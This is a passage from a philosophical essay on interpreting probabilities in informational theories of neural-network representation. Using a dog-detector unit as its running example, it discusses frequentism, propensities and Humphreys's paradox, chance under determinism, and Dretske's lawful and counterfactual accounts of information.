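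Rounding helps only if the layer is small. The digit networks that Gutknecht and colleagues studied had layers of five units with eight levels each, which allows 32,768 states for 60,000 images. They also trained a network to compress and reconstruct pictures of faces. Its layers had up to 2,048 units, and with eight levels per unit, layers that large have vastly more possible states than there are images. If each of the 100,000 training images gets its own state, the layer carries log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits about the image, the maximum possible, whatever the network has learned. We would then also expect removing any single unit to lose practically no information, and they found this in these layers in the versions with 128 units at the narrowest point.

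The opposite accident, a lack of information, is nearly impossible. Suppose 101 of 1,000 pictures show dogs, and some unit fires for exactly 500 pictures. The unit carries no information about dogs only if dogs are equally common among the pictures that turn it on and the rest. That is impossible here, because 101 dogs can't be split evenly between two groups of 500. On the finite reading, then, the unit must carry at least about eight millionths of a bit of information about dogs, even if it responds only to the colour of the sky. Yetman's first condition for representation, mutual information greater than zero, excludes almost nothing if we compute it this way.

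A similar objection has long been made about coins. Hájek (1996), in *“Mises redux” — Redux*, collected fifteen arguments against finite frequentism, and one of the best known is that no coin tossed an odd number of times could be fair. Under finite frequentism, a coin that is never tossed also has no probability of heads, which is odd, because a coin that is never measured still has a diameter. Likewise, if the data contain no night photographs that make the unit fire, the probability of a dog, given that the unit fires at night, is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

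Researchers rightly demand a large class and ignore millionths of a bit. But if the probability simply *is* the proportion in the class, three cases establish it perfectly. A researcher who says that three cases are too few must therefore think the probability is something else. Hájek's slogan for finite frequentism was "good methodology, bad analysis". Proportions are a poor candidate for what probabilities are precisely because they are an excellent way to find out probabilities.

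Finite frequentism remains defensible in one case, when someone asks only how a network encodes its training set. The proportions in the training images are then the subject of the question rather than evidence about something else, so the objection loses much of its force. But in that case, "this unit carries information about dogs" is a statement only about those particular images.

### Trouble with the endless run

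Hypothetical frequentism avoids chance correlations by using the frequencies that would occur in the long run instead of those in the actual data. In the long run, a unit that has nothing to do with dogs would fire equally often with and without them, so its mutual information with the presence of dogs would be zero. A chance match in three pictures would not count as information, because further pictures would eventually break the pattern.

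But no data set contains the endless run. If information depends on it, then information depends on what would happen if pictures kept arriving forever. There may be no fact about that, since it's unclear who would take the pictures or what they would show. Hájek thinks a frequentist who accepts the definition has to believe bizarre counterfactuals of this kind. That is awkward for frequentism, whose main appeal was that we could find probabilities by counting.

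A more precise problem is that the limiting proportion depends on the order of the run, which a definition that refers only to "infinitely many Bs" doesn't specify. Suppose the firings come in the pattern dog, dog, no dog, repeated forever. The limiting proportion of dogs is two-thirds. Now rearrange the same pictures so that they alternate dog, no dog, dog, no dog. Neither kind ever runs out, so every picture still gets a place, but the limiting proportion is now one-half. A finite proportion, such as 90 in 135, stays the same however we shuffle the pictures.

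Richard von Mises, who developed the frequency theory in the 1920s, had a partial answer. He counted only certain sequences, which he called *collectives*. The proportion in a collective must approach a limit, and it must have the same limit in any subsequence picked out by a rule that doesn't depend on the results, such as "every third picture". This excludes both of the tidy patterns above. The answer is only partial because we can arrange the same infinite stock of pictures into one irregular sequence whose limit is two-thirds and another whose limit is one-half. We would still need a reason to say that one of them is the sequence that would have occurred.

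Steeger replies more radically that the infinite sequence was never supposed to exist. Scientists often use a limit to describe something finite without believing in an infinite version of it. If we stretch a ball of radius 1 into a longer and longer cigar shape, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, which describes any long cigar very well. An infinitely long cigar would be an infinite cylinder, and the ratio for a cylinder, worked out by lengthening a finite one, is 2. So the limit of the ratio is useful, even though the infinite object would mislead us about long cigars. Hájek's arguments show that the infinite sequence is misleading in the same way, and Steeger takes this as a reason to ignore the sequence and keep the limit. A probability then approximately describes an actual proportion in a finite class, to within a tolerance we choose.

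This works rather well for the dog detector. P(dog | fires) is about two-thirds in both batches of pictures, and a proportion of 0.65 is consistent with that. The unit that responds to the sky carries no information about dogs, since eight millionths of a bit is within any reasonable tolerance of zero. Steeger also has in mind roughly *stable* proportions, which recur when the trial is repeated, and three lucky pictures don't establish a proportion like that.

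Approximate frequencies create particular problems for a theory of information. The tolerance is a convention, so whether a weakly responsive unit carries information will sometimes depend on a choice. Dretske's definition also requires a probability of exactly 1. If probabilities are specified only to within a tolerance, 1 and 0.999 may describe the same class equally well, and then we can't determine whether the class meets the definition. Approximate frequencies fit better with theories that require the signal only to raise a probability. Approximate frequencies also don't explain why the proportions are stable.

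### One picture

So far we have counted classes of pictures, but a network processes one picture at a time. If the unit fires for a particular picture, does that firing carry information about a dog?

On a frequency view, a single firing has no probability attached to it, since the picture either contains a dog or doesn't. Suárez illustrates the general point with radium atoms, half of which decay within 1,600 years. To a frequentist, the one-half belongs to the whole class of atoms, and a single atom can no more have a chance of decaying than it can be numerous, as the philosopher Hugh Mellor put it. If we treat the single case as its own class, the proportion is 0 or 1, and the activation carries either complete information or none, depending on what is in the picture.

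Demir suggested borrowing an idea from Hans Reichenbach and Wesley Salmon, two frequentists who worried about how probabilities apply to single cases. Reichenbach agreed that a probability has no meaning of its own for a single case. But we have to act in single cases, so we use the frequency in a suitable class as the *weight* of a statement about the case at hand. The weight of "there is a dog in this picture", given that the unit fires, is 0.67. An insurer does the same when it sets one driver's premium by the accident rate of similar drivers.

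Weights let us say something about the single picture, and the number is as objective as the frequency behind it. But applying a frequency to a single case raises two problems. First, the picture belongs to many classes (pictures that make the unit fire, pictures that make it fire at night, pictures from one photographer), and each would give it a different weight, so we need a rule for picking the class. Second, Reichenbach introduced weights to guide how people bet and plan when they don't know the outcome. If information consists in weights, it's no longer obvious that a firing would carry any information in a world without reasoners, and independence from reasoners was supposed to be one of the advantages of counting.

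### Whether a firing can mean "probably a dog"

Dretske's definition requires certainty, but the dog detector's firing makes a dog only two-thirds probable. One might try to avoid this difficulty by saying that the firing does carry information with certainty, namely that there is *probably* a dog. Several philosophers have proposed that natural signs mostly carry information of this sort. Smoke, for example, would carry the information that there is probably a fire.

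In 2015 Kraemer argued that individual signs can't do this if we keep Dretske's definition. Put the new content into it. The condition that the signal is about is now itself a probability, so the definition requires

P(the probability of a dog is 0.67 | fires, k) = 1,

and it requires the same probability to be less than 1 given k alone. This is a *second-order probability*, a probability of a probability. We know what it means for a certain share of pictures to show dogs. It is much less clear what objective fact could make it 0.3 probable, or certain, that the probability of a dog is 0.67.

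If the probabilities are finite frequencies, the second-order probability is 1, but only trivially. Two-thirds of the 135 pictures that make the unit fire show dogs. This is a fact about the whole class, so it holds for all 135 pictures, which gives the required probability of 1. The result would be the same if the share of dogs were 0.2 or 0.95, provided we put that number into the content. The second-order probability was also 1 before the unit fired, because whichever picture we draw, 135 of the 1,000 pictures make the unit fire and 90 of those show dogs. The firing therefore makes nothing certain that wasn't certain already, and the definition's second clause fails.

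We could change the content to "this picture belongs to a class in which two-thirds show dogs", where the class is the pictures that make the unit fire. This content becomes certain only when the unit fires, but learning that the picture belongs to that class is just learning that the unit fired.

The emptiness comes from using the same class at both levels, so we might use different ones. Suppose we have two albums of 1,000 pictures, one with 10% dogs and one with 50%, and we draw a picture at random from the two combined. The unit fires for 135 pictures in the first album, where the share of dogs among the firings is 0.67, and for 475 in the second, where it is 0.95. Given a firing, the probability that the picture came from the first album is 135 in 610, or 0.22. This second-order probability is nontrivial but still less than 1, so the firing doesn't carry the information that the probability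 of a dog is 0.67. It would do so only if the share of dogs among the firings were the same in every album with firings. We would also have to say which albums belong to the collection, and that is the original question about the input distribution, one level up.

Kraemer concludes that only *sequences* of signs carry probabilistic information. One column of smoke doesn't indicate that smoke goes with fire two-thirds of the time, but a long series of them does, at least approximately, and the information is there whether or not any animal learns it. Kraemer admits that "approximately" is vague. For the dog detector, if the long-run proportion is two-thirds, ten firings would typically show it to within about 0.3, and 135 firings to within about 0.08. The sequence must also include each firing's picture, or something else that separates the dogs from the rest, because a list of 135 firings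 looks the same however many dogs there were.

If Kraemer is right, then "this activation carries the information that there is probably a dog" is false of any single forward pass, however good the detector is. The 0.67 applies neither to a firing caused by a dog nor to one caused by a wolf. Mutual information is an average, so it doesn't assign a value to a single run either. A frequentist who wants to say what the network represents on a particular occasion would have to start with the activation type, which does have a proportion across the data, and then explain how each instance gets its content from the type, much as one utterance of "dog" gets its meaning from the word.

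## Propensities and chances: the probabilities are physical tendencies

Counting doesn't explain why proportions in one set of images often predict proportions in another. It also gives no probability to a single firing, although researchers and users often want to interpret single firings. Both the predictions and single-firing probabilities would make sense if a probability were a physical tendency that shows up in frequencies, much as the fragility of glass shows up in breakages. Philosophers call such a tendency a *propensity*.

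### What has the tendency, and to do what

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce compared the propensity of a die to a person's habit. We describe a habit by what the person would do on certain occasions, but the habit is distinct from those actions. Karl Popper took up the idea in the 1950s, partly to make sense of quantum mechanics, but he attributed the propensity to the whole arrangement, including the throw and the gravity that acts on the die, rather than to the die as Peirce had. Suárez recounts Popper's example of a loaded die that has a propensity of one-quarter to show a six. In very weak gravity the load hardly matters, so the propensity falls to nearly one-sixth, though the die is the same.

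If a propensity belongs to the object itself, as Peirce held, then a unit in a deterministic network has a tendency of either 0 or 1 to fire for a given picture. If it belongs to the whole arrangement, as Popper held, including whatever supplies the pictures, then the tendency can lie between 0 and 1, provided the source of the pictures has tendencies of its own.

Propensity theorists also disagree about what a propensity is a tendency to produce. On a *single-case* theory, it is a tendency to produce a particular outcome on a particular occasion. On a *long-run* theory, such as the one in Gillies's *Varieties of propensity* (2000), it is a tendency of repeatable conditions to produce certain frequencies if they are repeated many times. The long-run theory is close to hypothetical frequentism, but the probability belongs to the conditions, and the long-run frequencies are only their effect.

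Probabilities divide in a similar way into general and single-case ones, and Ismael (2011), in *A Modest Proposal About Chance*, thinks philosophers often confuse the two. The *general* probability that a pair of fair dice lands on double six is 1 in 36. It concerns a class of throws, is conditional on something (here, that the dice are fair), and doesn't change over time. The *single-case* probability that these two dice land on double six at noon today concerns one event and depends on when we ask. It is 1 in 36 just before noon and 0 or 1 just after. The dog detector's 0.67 is a general probability, not the probability for one picture at one time.

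Single-case propensities would therefore provide probabilities where frequencies don't. A coin that nobody ever tosses can still have a propensity to land heads, since a tendency doesn't have to show itself. Propensities also promise to explain frequencies. When two lumps of radioactive material decay at different rates, we explain the difference by their half-lives, which depend on the structure of their atoms. Suárez argues that a frequency can't explain this difference, because nothing explains itself. If the training and test images of handwritten digits came from one source with stable tendencies, that would explain why counts from the training images predicted results on the test images. Coincidences would also stop counting as information. An activation type could occur three times, each time with a dog, without any tendency for the two to occur together.

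### Loewer's challenge

Dretske wanted information to rest on lawful dependence rather than coincidence, so propensities seem like the natural reading of the probabilities in his definition. Loewer, commenting on Dretske's book in 1983, argued that propensities don't fit the definition.

The definition uses the probability of the condition given the signal, for example the probability that there is petrol in the tank given what the gauge reads. A propensity is a tendency to bring something about. Petrol in the tank brings about the reading, so the tank and gauge can have a propensity to give that reading when there is petrol. But the reading doesn't bring about the petrol, so it has no propensity to have come from petrol rather than from a stuck needle. If probabilities are propensities, the probability in the definition has no value. Dretske couldn't use the other obvious interpretations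 either, since degrees of belief would make information depend on minds and bare frequencies would count accidental correlations as information.

Dretske could hardly give up inverse probabilities, because he accepted that communication theory makes sense only if we can speak of the probability of a condition given a signal. The weak point in the challenge is its premise that a conditional propensity P(A | B) must be a tendency of B to bring about A. A long debate about propensities centers on that premise.

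### Humphreys's paradox

Paul Humphreys published the problem as a formal contradiction in 1985, and philosophers have called it *Humphreys's paradox* ever since. Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, goes through it again with the main replies. A source may send a photon towards a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others. Let I be the event that the photon reaches the mirror and T the event that it passes through. Suppose that the propensity for I is 0.5, that a photon which reaches the mirror has a propensity of 0.5 to pass through, and that no photon passes through without reaching it. The propensity for T is then 0.25, and Bayes's theorem gives

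P(I | T) = P(T | I) P(I) / P(T) = 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.

But the photon's tendency to reach the mirror can't depend on what happens to it afterwards, so the propensity for I given T should still be 0.5. This contradicts the theorem. We also get a contradiction without it, since multiplying P(T | I) by P(I) gives a propensity of 0.25 for both events to occur, but multiplying P(I | T) by P(T) gives 0.125.

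Other values for P(I | T) do no better. If a conditional propensity measures causal influence, the value is 0, because a later event has no influence on an earlier one. One could also argue that the earlier event has already either happened or not by the time of the later one, so the value must be 0 or 1. For the dog detector, this would replace 0.67 with 0 or 1. Humphreys concludes that propensities are not standard probabilities, and that the standard theory doesn't cover every kind of chance.

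Gillies replies with an example about frisbees. One machine makes 800 frisbees a day, of which 1% are defective, and another makes 200, of which 2% are defective. If a frisbee picked at random is defective, the probability that it came from the first machine is 2/3, because that machine made 8 of the 12 defective ones. Gillies takes this probability to be a tendency of the conditions to produce a frequency, not a tendency of the frisbee to have had a certain past. If we repeated the day's production and the draw many times, and counted only the days when the frisbee drawn was defective, the first machine would have made it on about two-thirds of them. Humphreys objects that this brings back a frequency within a class of selected days, which propensities were supposed to let us avoid. The objection is serious if one wants single-case propensities, but Gillies doesn't. Suárez, in *A Critique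 of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, regards Gillies's theory as the most accomplished empiricist theory of propensities, but criticises it for identifying propensities with probabilities.

David Miller and Christopher McCurdy try to keep single-case propensities. On their view, P(I | T) is the propensity of the situation before either event to develop so that I happens, given that it develops so that T happens. McCurdy adds that the value is 1 because the arrangement of source and mirror can't produce a transmitted photon without sending it to the mirror. Humphreys answers with the example of a radioactive source inside an imperfect detector. Nothing beforehand determines whether an atom will emit a particle, so Humphreys sees no reason why the prior propensity for an emission should rise to 1 given a later detection. Humphreys also objects that this view makes a conditional propensity just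 a ratio of two ordinary propensities, rather than a tendency of one event to affect another.

Schwarz's *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* offers what seems the best diagnosis, that the bar in P(I | T) can mean two different things. One is how likely the photon is to reach the mirror in a changed set-up, such as one where the mirror is opaque so that nothing gets through. That probability is still 0.5. The other is the share of the original set-up's propensity to produce T that is a propensity to produce I and T together. That share is 0.25 out of 0.25, or 1. If we call the original set-up S and write it as a subscript, then P_S(I) = 0.5 and P_S(I | T) = 1, and the two don't conflict. Suárez (2016), in *The Chances of Propensities*, similarly argues for representing chances by indexed probability functions rather than by conditional probabilities.

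This also answers Loewer, but only if a single set-up S has a tendency to put petrol in the tank as well as a tendency to move the needle. P_S(petrol | reading) then has a value. A gauge on its own has no tendency to fill the tank. Similarly, the frisbee problem has a solution only because the set-up includes the daily output of each machine, 800 and 200. Without those numbers, we couldn't work out from the 1% and the 2% where a defective frisbee probably came from.

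### Doing without the inverse probability

Demir's answer to the problem was to avoid inverse probabilities altogether. Mutual information is symmetric, so we don't have to calculate it from the uncertainty about the source that remains once we have the signal. If S is now the condition at the source and R the signal, we can write

I(S; R) = H(R) − H(R | S), where H(R | S) = −Σ P(s) Σ P(r | s) log₂ P(r | s).

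The outer sum runs over the conditions and the inner sum over the signals. The formula no longer contains P(s | r), and every conditional probability left in it is a forward one, which can be a propensity of a condition to produce a signal.

The information still depends on the base rate P(s), though, which weights the average in H(R | S) and enters H(R) through P(r) = Σ P(r | s) P(s). Even if the dog detector's 0.9 and 0.05 were propensities, the information it carries about dogs would drop from 0.27 bits to 0.03 if a hundredth of the pictures showed dogs instead of a tenth. The inverse probability also follows from the forward probabilities and the base rate by Bayes's theorem. So Demir's formula isn't needed if pictures have a propensity to show dogs, and it doesn't help if they have none.

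Demir's approach works better for yes-or-no questions. As long as the base rate isn't 0 or 1, mutual information is greater than zero exactly when the forward probabilities differ, and here 0.9 differs from 0.05 however many pictures show dogs. Similarly, P(dog | fires) is 1 exactly when the unit sometimes fires for dogs and P(fires | no dog) is 0. Dretske's strict requirement therefore has a forward version, in which the signal has no propensity to occur without the condition. This version concerns the firing alone, so it avoids Dretske's complaint that an average can't express the content of an individual signal. Forward propensities can determine whether a signal carries information but not how much. They do determine what Shannon called the capacity, the largest value that mutual information reaches at any base rate. For these numbers it is 0.62 bits, but this is only an upper limit on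 what the detector carries.

All of this assumes that the forward probabilities are propensities. That is plausible for a Geiger counter, because the counter's own physics makes it miss some particles, but it is false for a deterministic network. If s is the whole input, H(R | S) is zero, and once the network is fixed the information depends only on P(s).

If s is "there is a dog", the forward probability can be 0.9. That probability is not a propensity of the network, because it can fall to zero when only the photographs change, as with the daylight dogs. Loewer granted that a set-up could have a propensity to produce a signal and denied only that the inverse probability is a propensity. When the network is deterministic, even the forward probability can be a propensity only of a set-up that includes more than the network.

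### Where a chance set-up might lie

Training is an obvious place to look for physical chances, because a program shuffles the training pictures before the network sees them. If the program draws one of the dog detector's 1,000 pictures at random, the proportions among the pictures become probabilities for the next draw, and these belong to the whole arrangement of program, pictures and network. They look like genuine chances, but they depend on how an engineer sets up the program. Engineers often have it draw rare kinds of picture more frequently, so that the network gets enough practice on them. If the program draws dogs half the time, the probability that a picture shows a dog when the detector fires rises from 0.67 to 0.95, with the same pictures and the same weights. The weights also change during training, and once they are fixed the shuffling normally stops. A researcher can keep drawing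 training pictures at random, but the propensity then belongs to the researcher's sampling. It would be odd if what a unit indicates in a user's phone depended on that sampling.

The tendency could also belong to the process that produces the inputs. For example, a camera on a lamp post might photograph the pavement once a minute and send the pictures to the network. People in the neighbourhood walk their dogs at regular times, and the camera stays where it is. We would naturally say that the street, camera and network together tend to produce pictures with dogs, and that this tendency explains why the counts for March resemble those for April. Both forward and inverse probabilities have values in this set-up, and a long-run theorist such as Gillies could accept them.

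Pictures collected from the web are a harder case. Millions of people took them with different cameras and for different reasons, so it's unclear which conditions we would have to recreate to repeat "the process". Treating the download as a sample from a huge stock of pictures replaces the propensity of the process with a proportion in the stock.

The single-case theory does not need a repeated experiment, but we must still say when the chance is measured. Suppose an owner photographs their spaniel. A week before, the chance that the photograph would show a dog may have been 0.3. When the owner was already pointing the camera at the spaniel, it was perhaps 0.99. By the time the network processes the picture, the dog is in it and the chance is 1. Each of these could be a correct single-case chance, and nothing in the network or the activation gives a reason to choose one time over the others.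 If the chance is measured at the time of the firing, the picture's content is already fixed, so the firing does not raise any chances.

A third possible source of the probabilities is the population of users. An app for vets receives many more pictures of dogs than one for surveyors, and each population may have a fairly stable tendency to send certain pictures. However, a population can change in response to the network. If the app gets a reputation for recognising breeds, dog owners will install it, and the probability of a dog given a firing will rise although no weight has changed.

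Of these, the lamp post is the best case for propensities. Even there, the information depends on where the network is installed as well as on the network itself. If we copy the weights to a camera in a harbour, where dogs are rare and seals sometimes activate the unit, the copy will carry different information about dogs. Popper would accept this, since a loaded die also has different propensities in different places. It is a problem only for someone who hopes to work out what an activation indicates from the weights alone.

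### Chances in a deterministic world

The lamp post could face a more basic objection. If the laws of physics are deterministic, then the exact state of the street this morning settles which dogs will walk past, and every single-case propensity is 0 or 1, as it is for the network. Physicists generally expect quantum mechanics to keep its probabilities, but quantum events probably have little effect on when people walk their dogs. Yet we speak of chances for coins and roulette wheels, which seem to be nearly deterministic. In *Some Further Remarks on Propensity*, Suppes finds that people talk about propensities in very different ways even within classical mechanics, and he doubts that a deep, unified theory of propensities is possible. There are at least two well-developed accounts of how chance could be compatible with determinism.

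The *method of arbitrary functions* goes back to Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré. On a roulette wheel with alternating red and black pockets, a tiny increase in the speed of the spin is enough to change the colour. The speeds that lead to red and those that lead to black therefore alternate in very narrow bands. One croupier may tend to spin fast and another slowly, but neither can control the speed finely enough to favour one band over its neighbour, so about half of each croupier's spins land on red. The laws are deterministic, and the probability of red is close to one-half for almost any smooth distribution of speeds. As Suárez puts it, the dynamics turns a distribution over small-scale initial conditions into one over large-scale outcomes.

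This would be an attractive source of probabilities for activations, because we wouldn't need to know the input distribution exactly. But a dog detector differs from a roulette wheel. Its designers want it to give the same answer when the light gets slightly brighter or the dog moves a little to the left, so the pictures that make it fire form broad regions rather than thin stripes, and how often it fires depends heavily on which pictures arrive. Thin stripes do appear if we look at whether the sixth decimal of an activation is odd or even. This changes with the slightest change in the picture, so when the unit is on, the digit should be even about half the time for almost any smooth distribution of pictures.

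Probabilities of this kind carry almost no information about whether a picture contains a dog. Suppose a signal has nearly the same probability under every smooth input distribution. Pictures with dogs form one such distribution and pictures without dogs form another, so P(signal | dog) and P(signal | no dog) are nearly equal, and the mutual information between the signal and the presence of a dog is close to zero. In general, the less a signal's probability depends on the input distribution, the less the signal can indicate about the input.

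The method is more useful for the random shuffling. A shuffling program is usually deterministic too, and starts from a number called the *seed*. Neighbouring seeds produce completely different orders, so nearly any haphazard way of choosing the seed gives each picture about the same chance of coming first. If the engineer always uses the same seed, the order is the same every time and the chances are 0 and 1 again. Choosing the seed haphazardly therefore gives the pictures in a collection roughly equal chances, but it doesn't explain where the collection comes from.

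The other account is David Lewis's *best-system* theory, the subject of *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance* (Loewer 2004). Everything that ever happens can be summed up in many ways. A good summary is simple, informative and fits the facts, but improving it in one respect can make it worse in another. According to Lewis, the laws of nature are the regularities in the summary that best balances these virtues, and the chances are the probabilities in it. If 50.3% of all coin tosses land heads, the best summary will probably put the chance at one-half, because the gain in simplicity outweighs the slight misfit. Chances therefore depend on what actually happens but need not equal the frequencies.

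Lewis's idea can be extended to deterministic worlds. Loewer and the philosopher of physics David Albert have defended objective probabilities in statistical mechanics, which combines deterministic laws with a probability distribution over the possible initial conditions. The laws determine how this distribution changes over time, so it gives probabilities to both early and late events. Ismael notes that backward probabilities then follow from the forward ones, and Loewer's asymmetry between a signal and its cause is not a problem. Albert thinks that such a distribution settles, in principle, every question about what is likely. That would include the probability that the next picture from the lamp post shows a dog, given that the unit fires. Nobody could calculate this probability, and it depends on how we describe the situation, since "the unit fires" and "the unit fires on a rainy Tuesday"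 are different conditions and may give different probabilities.

We could also apply Lewis's idea to a data set by treating its pictures as if they were the whole world. A good summary of the 1,000 pictures might be that a tenth of them show dogs, and that the unit fires for nine in ten of the dogs and one in twenty of the other pictures. The summary wouldn't include a separate probability for an activation type that occurs three times, by luck always with a dog, because that would complicate it for the sake of three pictures. This improves on raw proportions. But someone has to decide how to trade simplicity against fit, and the decision could matter for a type that occurs thirty times. Suárez's complaint about frequencies also seems to apply, because chances that only summarise the pattern in the pictures can't explain it.

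Ismael instead treats general probabilities as a basic part of a physical theory, alongside its laws. Deterministic laws determine which futures are possible, but a scientist who doesn't know the exact present state also needs to know how much to expect each one. We can't simply treat all possibilities as equally likely, because there are many ways to divide them up, and different divisions give different answers. Including the general probabilities is justified because the theory as a whole predicts the evidence well. The single-case chance of an event at a time is then its general probability given all of history up to that time.

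This definition directly covers the world as a whole. A network, however, is an *open system*, which receives inputs from outside, and Ismael says that for open systems the probabilities take the form of a distribution over the outside variables. In some cases that distribution is statistical, as it might be for the lamp post with its months of pictures. In others it only expresses what somebody doesn't know, as it plausibly does for a person who sees that a unit has fired but can't see the picture.

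## Laws and counterfactuals: the probability of 1 stands for a lawful connection

Dretske's 1981 book explains its probability of 1 in terms of laws because he did not want information to depend on someone's ignorance or on a coincidental run of cases.

### What the 1 means

In a passage that Scarantino quotes, Dretske explains that a conditional probability of 1 means a lawful, or *nomic*, regularity between two types of event, which rules out the signal whenever the condition is absent. If P(dog | fires) is 1 in this sense, it is a matter of law that the unit doesn't fire without a dog.

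Reading the probability of 1 as a law rules out every mistake, whereas a limiting proportion of 1 allows some. It also avoids Humphreys's paradox, because the law restricts when the signal can occur and doesn't require a firing to have a tendency to bring about its own cause.

Dretske gives the example of a thermometer in a room at 72°F, when a room in someone else's house happens to be at 72°F too. The thermometer carries the information that its own room is at 72°F, because, where it hangs, it would not read 72 unless that room were at that temperature. It carries no information about the other room, because it would read 72 however cold that room was. If the two rooms happened to match all winter, counting cases would give a probability of 1 for both, but only the thermometer's match with its own room is lawful. Dretske even holds that a coincidence leaves the conditional probability unchanged,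 which makes sense only if probabilities already express lawful dependence rather than proportions.

The same goes for properties of one object. Even if every sphere in the neighbourhood happens to be plastic, a brain state can carry the information that a thing is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. This requires a law to be more than a generalisation without exceptions, since "all the spheres here are plastic" has no exceptions either. Dretske (1977) had proposed in *Laws of Nature* that a law relates properties, such as being water and containing oxygen, instead of summing up what is true of every individual thing.

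When a law connects two properties, any signal that carries information about the first also carries information about the second. For example, a signal that carries the information that a glass contains water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms. Similarly, a unit that indicates dogs in this sense also indicates mammals and things with hearts. A theory of content then needs a further condition to explain why the unit represents dogs and not things with hearts.

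The explanation covers only the probability of 1, so it gives no meaning to the dog detector's 0.67 or to the 0.27 bits that we calculated from such numbers. Dretske spoke of lawful regularities that are "statistical or otherwise", so perhaps 0.67 could express a statistical law. But the network is deterministic, so the law would have to govern which pictures it receives.

### The network's part of the connection

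The connection between a dog and a firing has two parts. The *world link* runs from the state of the world to the picture, and the *network link* runs from the picture to the activation.

For every possible picture, including those nobody will ever feed in, the weights determine whether the unit fires. Scarantino describes a demanding conception on which laws hold with maximal generality across time and space, survive counterfactual suppositions and mention no particular individuals. The network link does well even by this standard, because any machine that computes the same function will fire for the same pictures. Arithmetic determines which pictures those are, and on Scarantino's statement of Dretske's view, the regularity can hold by virtue of logic as well as a law of nature.

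The network link is not enough, however. Suppose the condition is that the picture itself shows a dog. We could, in principle, list every possible picture that turns the unit on and check whether all of them show dogs. Our detector fails this test because it fires for one dogless picture in twenty, and probably every real detector would fail too. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each usually with 256 possible values, and the detector would have to sort all the possible combinations, including static, collages and doodles, without ever firing for a picture without a dog. The exact activations of a whole layer can pass the test, but only because the whole picture can be recovered from them.

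More often, people want to use the unit to learn about the world, for example whether a dog was in front of the camera. The network link can't rule out a false alarm about that, even in principle, because someone could have painted the same picture or generated it on a computer, pixel for pixel, with no dog present. The unit receives only the picture, so it would fire either way. Whatever rules out firing without a dog must therefore lie in the world link, in the way light travels from dogs to lenses and in the fact that people rarely forge photographs.

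With its camera on the lamp post, the dog detector fired 135 times, 45 of them with no dog present. Suppose foxes caused all 45, and the camera is then moved to a fenced dog park that foxes can't enter. Every firing now comes with a dog, and this isn't luck, because the fence explains it. If someone takes the fence down, the firings will no longer guarantee a dog, although no weight has changed.

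No law of nature is about this fence, so if we take the demand for a law strictly, a firing in the park still doesn't carry the information that there is a dog. In 1988 Dretske relaxed the demand, requiring only "some condition, lawful or otherwise, that explains the persistence of the correlation", and the fence is such a condition. This seems the right change for networks, because the regularities that connect pictures to the world mostly depend on fences, camera mounts and people's habits.

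Scarantino thinks the change doesn't go far enough, because the correlation must still be perfect. A single fox that digs under the fence would destroy the information in every firing, including those that dogs cause. Dretske answered worries of this kind by saying that we may ignore some possibilities. The spring in a meter could weaken, but we treat its condition as fixed when we ask what the meter's reading indicates. He called such fixed circumstances *channel conditions*. In *Epistemology and Information*, he later included them in the probability itself, which becomes the probability of the signaled condition given the signal *within a background of stable circumstances B*. If the batteries in an instrument are new and working, the small chance that new batteries are defective doesn't count against its readings.

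For the network link, we need to set aside little more than the possibility of a faulty chip. For the world link, we must decide whether to set aside forgeries, statues and foxes, and Dretske admits that such decisions are partly arbitrary or pragmatic. Scarantino replies that some disturbances are too common to ignore. We may be able to ignore a demon who presses the doorbell, but children do press it and run away, so the ring doesn't make it certain that there is a visitor. Foxes on an ordinary street are more like the children than the demon, because they are common enough to matter.

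We also have to decide whether the connection must hold for a single signal or for every signal the device can send. In Dretske's example, eight employees choose one of themselves at random for an unpleasant task and send their employer a memo with the name. To protect Barbara, who is in poor health, they write "Herman" if she is chosen. A memo with "Herman" on it therefore means that either Herman or Barbara was chosen, while a memo with "Nancy" on it occurs only if Nancy was chosen. On average the memos carry 2.75 of the 3 bits needed to identify one person in eight. In 1981 Dretske held that a "Nancy" memo carries the information that Nancy was chosen, regardless of the average. Others answer that nobody should trust a channel that sometimes misleads, even when it happens to be right.

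A unit can be in the same position. Suppose that in the lamp-post pictures its activation often reaches 2 when there is no dog but never goes above 5 unless there is one. An activation above 5 can then carry the information that there is a dog if we consider each signal separately, but not if we judge the unit by its whole range.

### Conditionals in place of probabilities

If the lawful connection alone is enough for a signal to carry information, perhaps a theory of information doesn't need the probability. Loewer, who had argued that no available interpretation of probability suits Dretske's definition, suggested requiring instead that if the signal were to occur, the condition would have to have held. For example, if the unit were to fire, there would have to have been a dog. Philosophers call this a *backtracking* conditional because it goes from a later event to an earlier one.

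Understanding such a conditional requires an account of when a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened, is true. Schaffer (2004), in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, calls David Lewis's account the standard view. It uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things might have been. "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true, roughly, if C holds in the worlds most like the actual one among those where A holds.

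Backtracking conditionals fit this view badly. Suppose the pavement was empty and the unit stayed off. On Lewis's usual standard of resemblance, the closest world where the unit fires keeps the past the same for as long as possible, so it has the same empty pavement and some last-moment fault in the chip. The conditional "if the unit had fired, there would have to have been a dog" is therefore false. Dantas, in *An Informational Theory of Counterfactuals*, notes that theories based on similarity usually need extra assumptions to handle such cases.

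Loewer's conditional has the opposite problem when the signal does occur. Lewis counts a conditional as true whenever both halves are true, because no other world is as similar to the actual world as the actual world itself. If a clock has stopped at three, then at three o'clock the conditional "if the clock were to read three, it would be three" is true, and the stopped clock would count as carrying information about the time. We can avoid this by taking "would have to" to cover every relevant case in which the clock reads three, but the condition is then very close to the lawful regularity we started from.

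Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin reversed the conditional in 2006. *Problems with An Objective Counterfactual Theory of Information*, a blog post on their theory, reproduces their definition: x's being F carries information about y's being G exactly when it is "non-vacuously" true that x would not have been F had y not been G. Both events must be actual, so information can't be false. On this theory, the stopped clock carries no information, because it would have read three even if it had been four. The thermometer carries information about its own room but not about the other. Scarantino notes that the theory keeps the counterfactual in Dretske's explanation but drops the requirement that a law support it.

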